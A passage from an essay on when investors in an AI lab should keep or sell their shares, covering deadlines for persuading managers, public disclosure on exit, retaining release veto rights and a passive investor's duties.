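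S needs a deadline, because each refusal is evidence that the managers will never agree. Suppose S thinks there is a 50% chance that they can be persuaded, and that if they can, they have a 50% chance of agreeing in any six months. If they haven't agreed after six months, the chance that they can be persuaded falls to 33%. After a year it is 20%, and after 18 months it is 11%. S might reasonably wait a year for a change in testing policy, but if the dispute is about a release planned for next week, the deadline has to be next week.

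An investor that sells quietly hardly moves the share price, and nobody learns why it left. If the investor explains its reasons publicly, employees, customers and regulators can act on them, and managers who expect this have a reason to listen beforehand. The investor would need to agree with the lab in advance on what it may disclose, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise stop it from speaking. It must also be willing to stay if the lab does what it asked, or the managers gain nothing by complying.

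Even an investor that meets all four conditions should be more reluctant to invest new money than to keep its existing shares. The lab already has the money from past investments, but new money could buy the computers for the next dangerous model. S can hold its shares, keep its veto and refuse to invest again until the lab changes its policy.

Before it sells, S should also check what happens to its veto. Investment contracts often end such rights when the holder leaves, so S's exit could leave no investor able to stop a release. If S is still willing to use the veto and can't pass it to someone who would use it at least as well, it may have to stay past its deadline.

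P has no real way to influence the lab, so it can't justify keeping its shares on those grounds. But selling them would also change almost nothing, so the public would lose little either way. P can keep its shares without doing much wrong, provided that it votes carefully, joins other investors when they object, and doesn't tell its clients that it is making the lab safer.
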